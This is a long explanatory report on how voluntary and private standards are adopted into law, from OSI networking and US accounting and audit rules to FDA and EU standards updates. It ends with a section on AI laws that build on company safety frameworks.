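In the 1980s the US government tried to choose the protocols that computer networks would use. The International Organization for Standardization was developing a family of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection, or OSI, which many governments and large computer makers expected to become the worldwide standard. Its main rival was TCP/IP, the pair of protocols at the centre of today's internet. In 1985 a National Research Council committee advised the Defense Department to adopt OSI's transport protocol alongside its own, and eventually to use only OSI's.

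The government issued its OSI purchasing standard, known as GOSIP, in August 1988. From August 1990, federal agencies buying new network systems or major upgrades had to specify OSI protocols where these provided the functions they needed.

GOSIP required agencies to buy OSI products but not to use them. Agencies could also buy TCP/IP and run their networks on it, and many bought it. Suppliers often sold both. The internet protocols already worked, came free with a popular version of Unix, and connected users to thousands of universities and laboratories. OSI products were late, complicated and expensive, and they connected buyers to few other users. In 1995 the government dropped the mandate and let agencies choose other open protocols, including TCP/IP.

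TCP/IP and OSI both began as voluntary standards and both had government help, though the outcome is often described as a victory of voluntary standards over government. The Defense Department paid for TCP/IP's development and required every computer on the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, to switch to it on 1 January 1983. The mandate succeeded because the department ran the network and could disconnect anyone who refused. In 1982 its operators briefly blocked the old protocol to show that they would enforce the switch. Agencies faced no such penalty under GOSIP if they left their OSI software unused.

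Some of the work done alongside OSI stayed in use without a mandate. Carriers that sign telephone calls today use certificates in the X.509 format, which came from the directory standards developed with OSI in the 1980s.

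## Financial reporting and auditing

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can block the sale if the accounts break the rules. The private Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes those rules, and the SEC has accepted its standards in advance. In the 1930s, accountants had asked for a much looser system.

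### A few principles and a free choice of method

In September 1932, three years after the stock market crash, a committee of accountants wrote to the New York Stock Exchange about the annual reports of listed companies. The American Institute of Accountants' *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934), which reprints the letter, shows that the yearly charge for wear on a factory could vary by a hundred per cent or more depending on the method a company chose. For a $1 million machine that lasts ten years, the common straight-line method charges $100,000 every year, while a sinking-fund method at 5% interest charges about $79,500 in the first year and $123,300 in the last.

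The committee considered asking an authority to set detailed binding rules, as the Interstate Commerce Commission had done for railroads, but called the arguments against doing this for industry generally "overwhelming". It proposed instead that each company choose its own accounting methods within a few broad principles. The company would write its methods down, have its board adopt them, show them to any shareholder who asked, and report any change. Auditors would check the accounts against the company's written statement. California now uses a similar arrangement for AI developers' safety frameworks.

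The committee suggested five principles. One barred companies from counting a profit before they had made a sale, except in trades such as meatpacking, where nobody could work out the cost of each product. Another barred them from charging expenses to capital to improve their reported income.

In January 1933, the president of the New York Stock Exchange asked every listed company six questions about its audits and accounting (New York Stock Exchange, 1933). By October, the Exchange's committee had reported that the principles were generally accepted.

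### "Substantial authoritative support"

Congress gave federal regulators the power to prescribe accounting methods in 1933 and 1934. The SEC's chief accountant, Carman Blough, argued that the agency had neither the time nor the resources to write standards. At first, the SEC often let a company keep a doubtful method if the company disclosed it. The SEC Historical Society's *Substantial Authoritative Support* describes how a case involving the utility Northern States Power went beyond what the SEC would accept.

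In April 1938 a divided SEC adopted a test based on what the accounting profession accepted. If an accounting method lacked "substantial authoritative support", the SEC would presume that the accounts were misleading, whatever the notes disclosed. If the method had such support but the SEC disagreed with it, disclosure would be enough, unless the SEC had already published its own view.

The SEC did not say who counted as an authority. The accountants' institute took on that role, issuing 51 bulletins between 1939 and 1959. Its new Accounting Principles Board, whose members kept their jobs at accounting firms and companies, then issued opinions. A dispute over a new tax credit showed the board's weakness. In 1962 the board told companies to spread the credit's benefit over the life of the equipment they had bought, but several large accounting firms disagreed. The SEC allowed either method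 in January 1963, and the board accepted both the following year.

### Recognition of the FASB

In 1973 the profession replaced its part-time board with the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), whose members work full time and give up their previous jobs. That December the SEC announced that it would treat the FASB's standards as authoritative unless it decided otherwise.

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress set conditions on the SEC's recognition of private accounting standards in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The standard-setter must be a private body whose trustees serve the public interest, and most of them must have had no tie to an accounting firm for at least two years. It must be able to change its standards promptly by majority vote, and it must consider whether they should converge with international ones. On 25 April 2003, the SEC found that the FASB and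 its parent foundation met these conditions (SEC, 2003).

The SEC issued its finding as a policy statement, without the public notice and comment that a regulation requires, although the FASB consults the public on its draft standards. The SEC kept its power to write accounting standards itself, and the Act does not stop it from recognising a rival body.

### The audit standards that were meant to be temporary

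Before 2002, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) set the standards for auditing listed companies. Congress gave that job to a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In his *Opening Statement on Auditing Standards and Rules*, Gary Gensler, then chairman of the SEC, described the problem with the old system as a profession "writing its own rules".

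In March 2003 the profession was still announcing new auditing proposals that would apply to public companies. Day (2003), writing for the SEC's staff, objected that the press release gave a misleading impression of the role of the profession's auditing board. A month later, however, the PCAOB adopted almost all of the profession's existing standards, because it had only just opened and auditors needed rules to follow.

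The Act let the PCAOB adopt these standards without its ordinary rulemaking procedure, much as Congress had let OSHA adopt consensus standards in 1971. AICPA (2004) reprints the release, in which the PCAOB called the standards "interim" and promised to review them one by one. The table shows what happened to the main parts.

| Part of the profession's rules | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Auditing standards as they stood on 16 April 2003 | Kept |
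| Ethics rules on integrity, objectivity and independence | Kept |
| Review of each audit by a partner who did not lead it | Kept for firms already subject to it, but without the profession's own exemption process for small firms |
| The word "should" | Changed in 2004: an auditor must comply or show that an alternative met the standard's objective |
| AICPA membership, dues and peer review | Dropped |
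| Inspections by the PCAOB | Added by Congress |

The PCAOB openly defined "should" as stronger than advice but weaker than an absolute duty, in a rule that the SEC approved. This avoided the trouble OSHA had with scaffold guardrails.

The PCAOB also needed the AICPA's consent to publish the standards on its own website in 2004, according to the PCAOB's *Board to Publish Interim Standards on Web Site*. Auditors had been bound by the standards for about a year before the PCAOB published them online.

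#### How long "interim" lasted

The PCAOB adopted 49 interim standards in 2003, and 42 were still in use when Gensler joined the SEC in 2021. Some were already old when the PCAOB adopted them. The AICPA wrote the standard on "going concern", which covers whether a company can stay in business, in 1989. The AICPA has since updated many of its standards for private companies, so the auditor of a private company may follow a newer text than the auditor of a listed one.

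In 2022 the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said it was working on more than 25 standards in eight projects, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB ‘Up to the Task’ of Updating Standards, Tougher Enforcement*. Two large replacements followed in 2024. AS 1000 combined several old standards on an auditor's general responsibilities (Federal Register, 2024), and QC 1000 dealt with how an audit firm checks the quality of its own work.

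The PCAOB first set QC 1000 to take effect in December 2025. It then postponed the standard by a year because some firms could not get ready in time, which left 13 pieces of the old quality rules in force, including a sample statement of a firm's philosophy (PCAOB (2025)). In September 2026, after audit firms had objected to the cost, the PCAOB voted unanimously to cut the standard back (Ho, *PCAOB Scales Back Quality Control Standard Following Audit Firm Criticism*). It removed a requirement for the largest firms to have outsiders assess their quality controls, excused firms that do no relevant audits from designing a quality control system, and shortened the time firms must keep records from seven years to five (PCAOB (2026)). The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, and QC 1000 is due to take effect on 15 December 2026.

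The remaining interim standards are still in force largely as the PCAOB adopted them, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. In November 2026 the PCAOB proposed a narrow change to the interim standard on letters that auditors write for underwriters. Its staff expect to have a proposal on auditor independence ready in early 2027. They are still planning the work on fraud, illegal acts and going concern.

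Old standards can still be good, and PCAOB's *Interim Standards* describes the ideas in many of them as sound. Peirce (2023), in *Twenty Years, Forty %?*, cites an estimate by the PCAOB's chair that inspectors would find deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they had reviewed. This figure overstates the problem across all audits because inspectors pick many audits that look risky. It also doesn't prove that the standards failed, because a deficiency means that an auditor did not do what the standards require, which a better standard might not fix.

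### COSO and the meaning of internal control

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the managers of a listed company to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year. Internal control covers routines such as having one employee approve a payment and another record it. For larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on these controls. Congress did not define what makes such controls effective.

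In 1992, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) published a voluntary framework for internal control. Five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives had formed COSO after a run of corporate frauds in the 1980s. The framework divides internal control into five components: the attitude set by management, risk assessment, specific checks, the flow of information, and monitoring.

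The SEC's June 2003 rule required managers to use a "suitable, recognized" framework from a body that had consulted the public. The rule did not require COSO's framework, but the SEC's explanation of it named COSO's as suitable, along with British and Canadian alternatives. Nearly all American companies chose COSO's. Auditors already knew it, and a manager who picked another would have had to defend the choice.

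The SEC kept COSO's five components of internal control but narrowed the definition. COSO's definition covered financial reporting, efficient operations and compliance with the law. The SEC dropped efficiency and kept compliance only for laws that directly concern financial statements. A manufacturer that wastes steel can therefore still have effective controls under the rule, as long as it accounts for the waste correctly.

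The SEC also added a rule that managers may not call their controls effective if they find even one "material weakness". Under the PCAOB's first standard for these audits, from 2004, a weakness was material if it created more than a remote likelihood that the controls would miss a material error. Companies complained about the cost. The standard that replaced it in 2007, which the Federal Register lists as Auditing Standard No. 5, requires a "reasonable possibility" instead. Both definitions depend on what counts as a material error.

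### The 5% rule of thumb

An error in a company's accounts is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. The Supreme Court's more exact test, from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), is whether there is a substantial likelihood that the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of information. Auditors need a quicker test for everyday work, and many came to treat an error below 5% of profit as immaterial unless it involved theft. No standard-setter had adopted that threshold as a general rule, and the FASB concluded in 1980 that fixed percentages could not replace experienced judgement.

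In 1998 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, complained that some companies abused the rule of thumb by deliberately recording errors just under a percentage ceiling and then defending them as too small to matter. In August 1999 the SEC's staff issued *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99*. The staff had no objection to using 5% as a first step, but said that companies and auditors could not rely on it alone.

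Suppose a company books a $4 million sale in December, although the customer did not agree to buy until January. For simplicity, the whole amount is profit. The company has 50 million shares and pays tax at 25%.

| | As reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | $100 million | $96 million |
| Tax | $25 million | $24 million |
| Profit after tax | $75 million | $72 million |
| Profit per share | $1.50 | $1.44 |

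The error is 4% of the reported profit before tax and about 4.2% of the correct figure, so it falls below the 5% threshold either way. But if stock analysts had expected $1.48 a share, the company seems to have beaten the forecast by two cents when it missed by four. The staff listed hiding such a miss among the reasons a small error may be material. Others include turning a loss into a profit, keeping a company within the terms of a loan, and triggering a bonus for managers. If this company's executives earned a bonus for reaching $98 million before tax, the error would raise a second concern.

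Small errors can also build up. A company that overstates what it owes by $2 million a year for five years has a $10 million error on its balance sheet. If its profit this year is $100 million, the error is 2% of profit when measured by its effect on this year's profit, but 10% when measured by the amount needed to correct the balance sheet. Companies chose whichever method they preferred until 2006, when the SEC's staff told them to apply both.

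The 1999 bulletin is a staff view without the force of a rule, but courts have found it persuasive. In *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities* (2000), a federal appeals court relied on it in refusing to dismiss a case over fees worth about 1.7% of a company's yearly revenue.

The Justice Department treated its threshold for text contrast in nearly the opposite way. A website that narrowly misses that threshold can still be judged acceptable, whereas accounts can be judged unacceptable even when the misstatement is below 5%. The accounting approach makes the outcome harder to predict, which is a real disadvantage for honest companies, but with a fixed 5% limit, dishonest companies would have known exactly how much they could misstate.

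Auditors still use thresholds below materiality. They keep a running list of the errors they find and leave out those that are "clearly trivial", often by setting a cut-off at a small percentage of the materiality figure. The PCAOB plans staff guidance on how to choose that cut-off.

### European endorsement and the cuts to IAS 39

Since 2005, EU law has required listed companies to use international accounting standards in their group accounts. The standards come from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London. The European Commission adopts each standard separately, after expert advice and a vote by member states, whereas the SEC accepted future standards in advance. To adopt a standard, the Commission must find that it serves the European public good.

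The Commission used this power in November 2004 on IAS 39, the standard for financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives. It adopted most of the text and cut two parts.

One cut removed an option to report debts at their market value. Under this option, a company can record a profit because its own credit has worsened. If investors begin to doubt that a bank will repay its €100 million of bonds, the price of the bonds may fall to €90 million, and the bank would record a €10 million profit. The European Central Bank and banking supervisors feared that companies would misuse the option. The EU restored it after the IASB narrowed it in June 2005.

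The other cut helped banks, particularly in France, that fund long-term loans with money from current accounts. Customers can withdraw this money at any time, though most leave it there for years. Banks use derivatives to protect themselves against changes in interest rates on these deposits. IAS 39 did not let them match the gains and losses on the derivatives against the deposits in the way they wanted, so their reported profits would have swung from year to year. The Commission deleted the sentences that prevented this matching.

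Few banks have used this second exception, but it has lasted longer than the argument that led to it. IFRS 9 replaced most of IAS 39 in 2018 but let companies keep using the old hedging rules. In 2026 the IASB proposed to withdraw IAS 39 altogether, with comments due by 30 November, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026).

The EU endorses standards one at a time, which gives it more control than the SEC's blanket recognition, but each part it leaves out makes European accounts harder to compare with others. Since 2007 the SEC has let foreign companies file under international standards without converting their figures to American rules, but only if they follow the IASB's full text, which gives companies a reason to avoid the EU's exceptions.

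The power to cut parts of a standard can affect the standard even when nobody uses that power. In October 2008, with banks failing, European governments pressed the IASB to let banks stop reporting some assets at market value. The IASB changed IAS 39 without its usual public consultation, and the EU endorsed the change two days later.

### Climate disclosure

Laws on climate reporting took much of their vocabulary from two voluntary texts. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which an international group of financial regulators set up in 2015, recommended 11 disclosures under the headings of governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, written by an environmental institute and a business council, sorts a company's emissions into three "scopes": emissions from its own boilers and vehicles (scope 1), from the energy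 it buys (scope 2), and from its suppliers and customers (scope 3).

| Law | What it took | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| SEC climate rule, 2024 | Much of TCFD's structure; definitions close to scopes 1 and 2 | SEC suspended it in April 2024 and stopped defending it in court in March 2025 |
| California climate-risk law, 2023 | TCFD's recommendations | An appeals court blocked enforcement in November 2025 while it considered a challenge |
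| California emissions law, 2023 | The Protocol's method and all three scopes | State regulators set August 2026 for the first reports; scope 3 starts in 2027 |
| EU sustainability reporting directive, 2022 | Concepts from both texts, in the EU's own standards | EU delayed it for most companies in 2025, then agreed to limit it to those with over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover |

In flammable waste and hearing aids, regulators kept the test method and argued about the limit. The SEC instead kept definitions but let companies choose how to calculate their emissions, provided they described the method. It also proposed to cover scope 3 emissions, but dropped them after companies objected that they would have to collect data from thousands of suppliers. California kept both the method and scope 3. The legal disputes have mostly concerned whether governments may force companies to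 publish this information at all, so they offer little evidence about the quality of the voluntary standards.

### Money, oversight and the power to override

A private rule-maker that depends on donations has a reason to please its donors. Until 2003 the FASB's parent foundation relied on contributions from accounting firms and companies, as well as sales of publications. The IASB also sought donations, and when its fundraisers approached Enron in 2001, an executive there wanted to know whether donating would bring access to the rule-making, according to an email that Senate investigators later released.

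The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced the donations that funded the FASB with a compulsory fee on listed companies. The SEC reviews the fee, which may not exceed the FASB's recoverable budget expenses. Companies still pay for the standards, but they can no longer withhold money when they dislike a proposal.

Stock options offer a rough test of what the fee achieved. In 1993 the FASB proposed that companies count options given to employees as an expense. The Senate passed a resolution against the proposal by 88 votes to 9, and in 1995 the FASB settled for disclosure in the notes. It tried again after the fee began and made the expense compulsory in December 2004, although the House of Representatives had passed a bill to stop it. Enron's collapse had weakened the companies' case in the meantime, so the fee does not fully explain the different outcome.

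Stable funding did not protect the FASB from pressure by Congress. At a hearing in March 2009, members told the FASB's chairman to relax the rules on valuing assets in frozen markets, or Congress would do it. The FASB acted within about three weeks.

The SEC has rarely used its power to override the FASB. In the best-known case, the FASB told oil companies in 1977 to charge the cost of dry wells against profit immediately. Smaller producers objected, and in 1978 the SEC declined to enforce the standard. It proposed its own method, based on the value of oil still in the ground, but abandoned it in 1981 because the estimates were too unreliable. The SEC says overrides are rare partly because it respects the FASB's independence. They may also be rare because the two staffs talk constantly, so the FASB learns what the SEC wants before voting.

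The SEC oversees the FASB and the PCAOB partly through appointments. The FASB's foundation must tell the SEC whom it plans to appoint and consider the SEC's views, but the foundation makes the final choice. It named the FASB's next chair in 2026, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Public Policy and Technical Alert* (2026). The SEC controls the PCAOB much more tightly. It appoints the members, approves the budget and every standard, and since a 2010 Supreme Court decision has been able to remove members without showing good cause.

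This control makes the PCAOB answerable to an elected government, and its agenda now changes with elections. After the 2024 election, it set aside projects on illegal acts by clients and on performance figures for audit firms. Some investor advocates had supported both projects, and audit firms had criticised them. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard Setting Priorities for the First* (2026) reports that the PCAOB asked for comments on both again in June 2026. The FASB is more independent of the SEC, and it has had steadier leadership and revised its standards far more often.

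The PCAOB was slow to replace the interim audit standards, despite close supervision, public money (a budget of $385 million for 2024) and full legal power to rewrite them. Congress had set no date for the interim standards to lapse, so the profession's old text stayed in force whenever the PCAOB was busy, divided or under new management.

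## Updating a standard after it becomes law

Standards bodies revise their texts every few years, but a law that cites a particular edition stays with that edition until someone amends the law. OSHA's 1971 exposure limits and EPA's 1978 flash-point test stayed in force long after the private bodies behind them had revised their standards.

### Why American rules name one edition

A dated reference cites one specific edition of a standard, while an open-ended reference covers whichever edition is newest. Federal agencies may use only dated references. The Office of the Federal Register limits each approval to a single edition, and OMB's circular on standards tells agencies to include the date of issue. To adopt a newer edition, an agency normally has to propose the change, take public comments and issue a new rule.

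Bremer gives several reasons for banning open-ended references. Firms need to know which text binds them on a given day. The agency remains responsible for its rules, and the next edition of a standard may not be good even if the first was. An open-ended reference would also let a private committee change federal law without public comment, which may breach the constitutional limits on delegating government power.

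Rules that cite a specific edition of a standard go out of date. In 2012, OSHA's regulations still cited crane standards from the 1960s. Manufacturers tend to build to the current edition, so an employer may be unable to buy equipment that meets the old one. The newer equipment is probably safer, but using it can technically break the rule.

Agencies sometimes have good reasons to keep an old edition. Standards bodies often revise on a fixed schedule, so a new edition may contain too few useful changes to justify a rulemaking. The new edition may also weaken a requirement, or it may suit the industry that wrote it better than it suits the regulator's purpose, as EPA found with its flash-point tests.

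### Ways to deal with an outdated edition

The quickest way to change the citation itself is a direct final rule. The agency skips the proposal and publishes a rule that takes effect on a set date unless someone files a serious objection. The Federal Aviation Administration generally allows 60 days for objections. The Coast Guard used the procedure in 2011 to align its inflatable life jacket rules with the industry standard.

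A single serious objection can force the agency to start again, so direct final rules suit only uncontroversial updates. Bremer adds that agencies with extra procedural duties, such as OSHA, may be unable to use them, although OSHA used one in 2012 to update its rules on hard hats.

Other remedies leave the old citation in place. For example, the Coast Guard approves safety equipment before manufacturers can sell it as Coast Guard-approved, and it may accept a design built to a newer edition if the manufacturer shows that the design works at least as well. This approach puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer and works only where an agency gives permission in advance.

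An agency that inspects firms can instead choose not to punish those that follow a newer edition of the standard. OSHA told Bremer that it might record a "de minimis" violation, meaning one with no direct effect on safety, against such an employer. The employer would avoid a serious penalty but still have a violation on record, perhaps for failing to buy something no longer sold. Some agencies ignore such cases, which spares the employer the stigma, but other firms cannot tell from the published rule what the agency will tolerate.

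An agency can also write a general duty into its regulation and name the private standard only in guidance, which it can revise without public comment. Bremer advises against this. The agency may have trouble penalising a firm that ignores the guidance, and if firms feel they have to follow it anyway, the agency has in effect made a rule without consulting the public.

Congress has gone further for a few consumer products by setting procedures for updating their standards. When ASTM revises its toy standard, it notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The new edition becomes law 180 days later unless CPSC decides within the first 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. The 2023 edition became mandatory this way in April 2024. For swimming-pool drain covers, CPSC must decide that a revision is in the public interest, but then needs to give only 30 days' notice. For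 all-terrain vehicles, CPSC must still propose a rule and take comments, but Congress set deadlines for both steps.

If the agency does nothing, an ordinary dated reference stays with the old edition, while the toy law brings in the new one. Inaction is therefore riskier under the toy law if ASTM weakens a requirement, and CPSC needs staff who can assess a long technical text within 90 days. Agencies can make that assessment easier by sitting on the committees that write the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission does this at the body that writes business standards for gas and electricity companies, and that body has revised its standards in response to the commission's orders.

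### FDA's lists of recognised standards

FDA can adopt a new edition of a standard without writing a rule, because recognised standards are optional evidence in a device application. It publishes the changes in numbered lists under a 1997 law. It issued list 063 on 20 March 2025 (FDA, 2025) and list 064 on 26 June (FDA, *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997*, 2025).

FDA's List 065 took effect on 19 February 2026 with 31 new standards and more than 75 other changes, according to In Compliance's *FDA Updates Recognized Standards List*. FDA's August 2026 notice, List 066, added 35 standards, 31 of them for dentistry, and recognised newer editions of 29 others.

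FDA can update its list of recognised standards by notice, without a rulemaking, but its staff still have to review each edition, and the delay varies. In February 2026, FDA recognised a standard for sleep-apnoea masks about three months after ISO published it. In the same notice, it replaced an older standard for external pacemakers with an edition from January 2020. Congress requires FDA to answer a request for recognition within 60 days.

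Manufacturers may have spent years testing a product against the old edition, so FDA usually accepts both editions for a while. The information sheet for each standard gives the end date. FDA accepted declarations based on the 2017 edition of ISO 18562-2, a standard on breathing equipment, until 5 July 2026, according to the sheet quoted by Johner Institute, a consultancy. It will accept the 2002 edition of ISO 10993-17, on toxic risks from device materials, until 20 December 2026, according to Exponent's *FDA Adds ISO 10993-17:2023 Recognized Consensus Standards*. It will accept the 2018 edition of ISO 10993-1 until July 2029, just over three years after it recognised the replacement.

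FDA sets the length of the transition period by weighing the effect of delay on public health against the difficulty of the change for manufacturers. It may allow no transition if the new edition deals with an urgent health problem. It can also extend the period. In June 2025 it replaced version 3.1 of a system for scoring software security flaws with version 4.0, and in August 2026 it gave manufacturers more time to use version 3.1.

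According to FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), a device cleared under an old edition of a standard stays legal after the edition changes, and a later applicant may still compare a new product with that device. But the applicant cannot rely on a declaration that the new product meets the withdrawn edition. If an edition changes while FDA is reviewing an application, the agency generally continues with the old one but may ask about any new safety issue.

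FDA accepts comments on its lists of recognised standards at any time but does not wait for them before adding a standard. This is easier to justify when the standard is optional than when it is binding. FDA's quality rule, by contrast, requires device makers to follow the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, and FDA will need a new rulemaking to adopt another edition.

### How long a European standard takes

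The EU also updates a standard by publishing a citation, but the review beforehand is slower. A new edition gives firms the presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Until then, firms that want the presumption must use the older cited edition, even if the standards bodies have replaced it.

At a European Parliament committee meeting in March 2026, speakers said that European standards take eight years on average. In reply, CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* referred to a Commission evaluation that put the 2024 average at 6.1 years, from the Commission's request for a standard to the standard's citation. The table combines the Commission's figures with the two bodies' own data on drafting.

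| Stage | Responsible | Average time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | Commission | 1.7 years |
| Drafting, including reviews by outside assessors | CEN and CENELEC | 3.1 years for texts written in Europe; 4.4 years for texts based on ISO or IEC work |
| Offering the standard for citation | CEN and CENELEC | 0.3 years |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Commission | 0.9 years |

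The stages add up to 6.0 years for a text written in Europe and 7.3 years for one based on international work. Eight years is therefore too high as an average, though it is close to the total for international texts.

CEN and CENELEC say that they account for around half of the total time. In the table, their stages take 57% of the time for European texts and 64% for international ones, although the outside reviews take up part of that. The two bodies blame much of the delay on the extra checks for standards that support EU law, and point out that they draft other standards in 2.6 or 2.7 years.

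The comparison only partly supports them. The gap is about six months for European texts and nearly two years for international ones, and some of it may exist because standards that support legislation cover harder or more disputed subjects. Even without the checks, drafting would take more than two and a half years.

The Commission, CEN and CENELEC have all shortened the last stages of the process. The time the Commission takes to cite a standard fell to 0.7 years in 2026, and since 2025 CEN and CENELEC have offered each standard for citation as soon as they publish it instead of in quarterly batches. Slow drafting matters most when a legal duty is due to start before the standard that explains it is ready, as has happened with the EU's AI Act.

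A court ruling helps explain why the Commission checks so carefully. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over defective stone beneath a Dublin youth centre, the EU's Court of Justice held that a cited harmonised standard is part of EU law. The Commission says it then strengthened its oversight of drafting and moved its citations to the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. Parliament and member states can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

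### Automatic updates or fixed editions

An open-ended reference would end most of these delays, but it would let a private committee change the law. How much that matters depends on what the committee changes. Few people outside a laboratory will care if ASTM allows a digital thermometer in place of a mercury one, but a change to an ACGIH exposure limit affects workers' health and employers' costs. An open-ended reference to ACGIH's list would have given American workers stricter limits for many chemicals decades ago, but it would also have brought the list's weaknesses into law.

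A fixed edition protects the public from changes that no official has examined. But an agency with too few staff may leave the old text in place for decades without ever reviewing whether it is still adequate. This inaction is also harder to challenge than a new rule, because the agency has not published any reasons for it.

Governments accept automatic updating in some settings. The SEC recognises the FASB's future accounting standards, but it supervises the FASB closely and can override it. OSHA requires safety data sheets to show ACGIH's current exposure limit, but this does not require firms to meet that limit. The toy law is a reasonable compromise for binding standards, because new editions take effect without a full rulemaking but a public agency can still reject them.

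### Who may read a standard that is law

Standards bodies usually claim copyright in their texts and use sales income to pay for writing them. In 2012, ASTM's toy standard cost $71, ISO's about $210 and the European one about $379. American agencies traditionally met their duty to make cited standards reasonably available by keeping a copy in an office where visitors could read it.

Bremer (2015), in *A Multidimensional Problem*, agrees that cited standards should be free to read online but argues that the government should negotiate this with publishers. If standards bodies lost their sales, they might charge people to take part in drafting, which would shut out small firms and consumer groups, or they might depend on donors who expect influence. But the loss might be modest, because by her rough estimate federal rules cite only 2–4% of American private standards, and publishers could still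 sell the rest. The cited standards may sell better than most, though.

In early 2012 Congress took a stricter approach with pipelines, barring the federal pipeline safety agency from citing standards that were not free online. The agency negotiated for more than a year and a half but could not get free access to some of its most important standards, including parts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. In 2013 Congress relaxed the ban so the agency could keep using them. By then, publishers had voluntarily put about two-thirds of the agency's cited standards online.

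Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit, posts standards that governments have made law. ASTM and two other publishers sued it in 2013. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that posting these standards for free, for non-commercial purposes, was fair use, an exception to copyright.

The publishers could not show that years of free copies had hurt their sales, partly because regulators were slow to adopt new editions. By the time of the appeal, the publishers had updated all the standards in dispute, and the court thought that many engineers and builders would still pay for the newest edition. This argument is weaker when an agency keeps its citations up to date.

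The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law, and its ruling covered only non-commercial copying. In a similar case, a federal court in Pennsylvania refused in October 2024 to order UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online, to take down ASTM standards while the case continued. ASTM appealed. Standards publishers have supported the Pro Codes Act, a bill that would let them keep the copyright in standards cited in law if they made those standards free to read online. The bill won a majority in the House of Representatives in July 2024 but fell short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

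The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result on different grounds. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for four toy safety standards. The Commission refused because it wanted to protect the publishers' commercial interests. In case C-588/21 P, decided on 5 March 2024, the Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure because the standards were part of EU law. It did not decide whether such standards can be copyrighted. That December, ISO and IEC sued to challenge the Commission's release of some of their standards.

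The European Commission reads the 2024 ruling as covering a standard only after it is cited in the Official Journal. It says that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry, but people outside the committee have no general right to see earlier versions or learn which companies the drafters work for.

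## What AI laws have taken from company safety frameworks

The largest AI developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to. California, New York and Illinois have since made them compulsory, and the EU expects them from developers that sign its code of practice. Legislators had no technical standard to cite. They adopted the practice of writing a framework and left much of its content to each company.

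### From company policies to statutes

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold. OpenAI followed with its own framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

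That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework, to say at what point a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that point. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary texts, counts the Seoul commitments among the lightest. But the promise not to develop or deploy such a model went further than any of the three state laws.

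California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, which drew on their report. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "very light-touch".

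In the findings at the start of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already established frameworks as an "industry best practice", but added that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said it would "formalize practices" that many frontier companies already followed.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was initially stricter than California's SB 53, but the final version is close to it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes all three states as using the same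 core template.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but gives little detail on how. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 supplies that detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies and others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Companies that decline, as Meta did, must show the European Commission that they comply in another adequate way. Developers can rely on the Code until harmonised standards exist.

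It is hard to say exactly who influenced whom, because many of the same people worked on several of these texts. CSIS notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group drafting the EU Code, and that one author of the California experts' report was vice-chair of another drafting group. Anthropic also published a proposal for legislators while the state bills were under debate. But the company frameworks came first, about two years before SB 53.

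### The parts compared

| Part | Company frameworks | State laws | EU Code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written framework | Voluntary | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Signatories must write one, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office | Kept and made binding |
| Capability thresholds | Each company sets its own | Same | Same, but the company must justify the remaining risk | Kept |
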